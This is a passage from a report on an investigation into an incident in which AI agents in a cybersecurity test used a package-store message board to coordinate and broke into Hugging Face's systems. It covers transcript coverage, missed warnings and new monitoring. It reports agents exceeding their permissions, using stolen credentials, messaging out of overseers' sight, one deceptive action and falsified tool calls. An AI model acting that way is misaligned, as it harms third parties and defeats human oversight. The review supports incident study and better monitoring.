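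Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:10. This assumes every entry took equally long. If a single command right after entry 200 had run for 25 minutes, the real time of entry 220 would be about 10:27.

The investigators tested their time estimates by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. In about 139,000 of these tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the known time. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

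However, the worst error in the large test was about nine hours, and the test mostly used stretches where known times were close together. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript could easily be worse. These errors make it harder to tell which agent did something first. At least three agents seemed to have made one discovery before the agent that announced it, but the investigators couldn't rule out that the estimated times were wrong.

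Even with exact times, the accounts disagree in places. OpenAI dates the first message after it rebuilt the package store to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say that an agent set up the main message board at about 23:00. They probably counted different events. The agent that set up the main board spent about seven hours creating test entries before it wrote anything addressed to other agents.

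### What a sample of 100 messages can show

OpenAI chose which transcripts to provide, so the investigators needed to know how much was missing. They could use the message store to find out, because it also contained messages from agents whose transcripts OpenAI had not provided.

The first set, of about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of known steps in the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found the writer of only 3 of those 15. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. With a sample of that size, the true share was probably between 20% and 30%, so searching for known steps had missed most of the activity.

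For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the main message store, which produced 1,196 transcripts and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages, with these results:

| Result | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
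| Did not find the agent | 1 |

If the transcripts cover a share *c* of all messages, the chance of finding the writers of 100 random messages is *c*¹⁰⁰. For a coverage of 97%, this is

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%.

The investigators found the agent behind 99 of the 100 sampled messages, so the best estimate of coverage is 99%, and they can be 95% confident that the true figure is above about 95%. If they had found all 100, that lower limit would have been about 97%. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents in their transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, which is likely but slightly stronger than this sample alone can prove.

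The transcripts are probably between 86% and 97% complete, according to a separate estimate based on the 93 messages with a known action. This range fits the investigators' own estimate of a bit over 90%.

In a sample of messages, an agent that wrote 1,000 was 1,000 times as likely to appear as an agent that wrote one, so the transcripts could cover 99% of messages but a smaller share of agents. Agents that only read messages couldn't appear at all. A sample can also easily miss rare events. If one message in 200 belonged to a separate project, a sample of 100 would have only a 39% chance of including one from that project.

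The transcripts and the message store both came from OpenAI. The sample shows that they match, but it would not reveal an agent missing from both. Comparing the transcripts with the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded would be a stronger test, because Hugging Face collected those records itself.

### Gaps that remained

When OpenAI's system reset a container, it returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but the messages the agent had sent stayed in the store. One agent later came across its own messages and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of these agents' activity after the agents found the message board. Other transcripts seem to have ended early.

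OpenAI estimates that the main message store held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package system. The investigators also found a few exchanges between agents on outside services, and think such exchanges were a small minority.

About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool calls. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

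Lack of access to the model was the biggest obstacle to explaining the agents' behaviour. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't test what an agent would have done without a particular message, so they based their conclusions about influence on the order of events and the agents' written reasoning. A transcript in which an agent reads a request, reasons about it and then joins the attack is good evidence, but Vaid's experiments with copied cheating show how misleading such a transcript can be.

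Under the agreed scope, the investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, or what the agents did after 13 July. OpenAI's report covers some of these questions, and OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and their scope did not include confirming it.

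### AI agents as investigators

Three people could not have read the transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI analysts. These were agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed large groups of subagents. The work used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided the credits for free.

The AI analysts searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents. They explained what was happening in each passage they found and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest and wrote up their conclusions, and the people checked what they could.

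The AI analysts made many mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. None of those agents alerted anyone. The AI analysts also wrote over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings.

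Bias was harder to detect than plain error. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a deceptive action without making clear that the action was deceptive, and a second AI analyst then suggested that the description made the action sound too serious.

GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but acknowledge they might not have noticed. It would have been useful to repeat some of the searches with another developer's model as a check, and to count errors by hand in a random sample of labels, at least for the headline figures.

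Wijk and colleagues think that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI help. Both points seem right. The AI analysts were most useful for finding passages for people to read. Their summaries of what those passages meant were the least reliable part of their work.

Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models as analysts, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. OpenAI's filters also blocked requests from the METR and Redwood team, until OpenAI gave them a version without the cybersecurity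 filters. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model for this purpose before they need it.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI had a good deal of control over the investigation of its own models. It agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, set the dates, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report only paraphrases many other passages.

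Wijk and colleagues report that they took no payment apart from the credits and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

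The investigators reported that the first set of about 285 transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI confirmed this with its own larger sample of messages, then provided a much fuller set. This is somewhat reassuring, because a company trying to hide the extent of the incident would have had little reason to do so. The report's narrow scope is a more serious limitation, because readers can't use the report to judge whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

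### The warnings before July

OpenAI's own report contains most of the evidence on that question. It describes three occasions on which staff saw part of the problem:

- **26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board in the package store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
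- **5 July:** After heavy use by agents had made the package store fail, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

Responders found the message board on 27 June, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the finding didn't reach the people who decided whether to resume the tests. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

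OpenAI has since changed its monitoring. Language models now check the reasoning and actions of agents in training runs and tests of its most advanced models. Previously, such checks focused on internal coding work. OpenAI aims to extend them to every case where a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying result. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines and building a tool to stop all runs of a particular test or agent at once.

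OpenAI says that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different intrusion. The report doesn't give the monitor's false alarm rate. Monitoring may also become less effective if newer models write down less of their reasoning, as both AISI and OpenAI have found.

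The 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitor, because on 27 June the run continued even though the alert came and the responders understood what the agents were doing.

### Records that would have shortened the work

Much of the investigators' effort went into recovering facts that OpenAI's systems could have saved automatically.

| Missing record | What the investigators did instead |
| --- | --- |
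| The time of every action | Estimated it from moments when agents happened to see a clock |
| The agent instance behind each message | Searched the transcripts for its writer |
| A list of the runs that used the package store | Worked from a small selection until the third visit |
| A full copy of each transcript, saved outside the container | Estimated how much the resets had erased |
| The reason each run ended | Guessed why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July |
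| A locked copy of each message | Looked for signs of tampering in a copy from 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator access |

The second and third would probably have saved the most time. Until early July, many of the agents used the same credential for the package store, so the store couldn't distinguish them. A separate credential for each agent instance would have let the store log the writer of every message. Tracing 100 messages would have required looking up 100 entries. The log would also have listed every agent that used the store, so the investigators could have asked for the right transcripts on their first day.

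The agents reached Hugging Face through an outside sandbox, using other people's credentials. Even if the agents had been given separate credentials, Hugging Face would not have received their identifiers or any trace context. A protected log of every outgoing request from the test environment would have helped more. After Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched it for requests to Hugging Face or the outside sandbox, and might have found the connection that day.

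OpenAI had good safety reasons to lock away the research model, but this prevented the most direct test of why the agents joined in. OpenAI could instead have let approved investigators rerun selected agents on a machine with no network connection, with and without the messages that seemed to have persuaded them.
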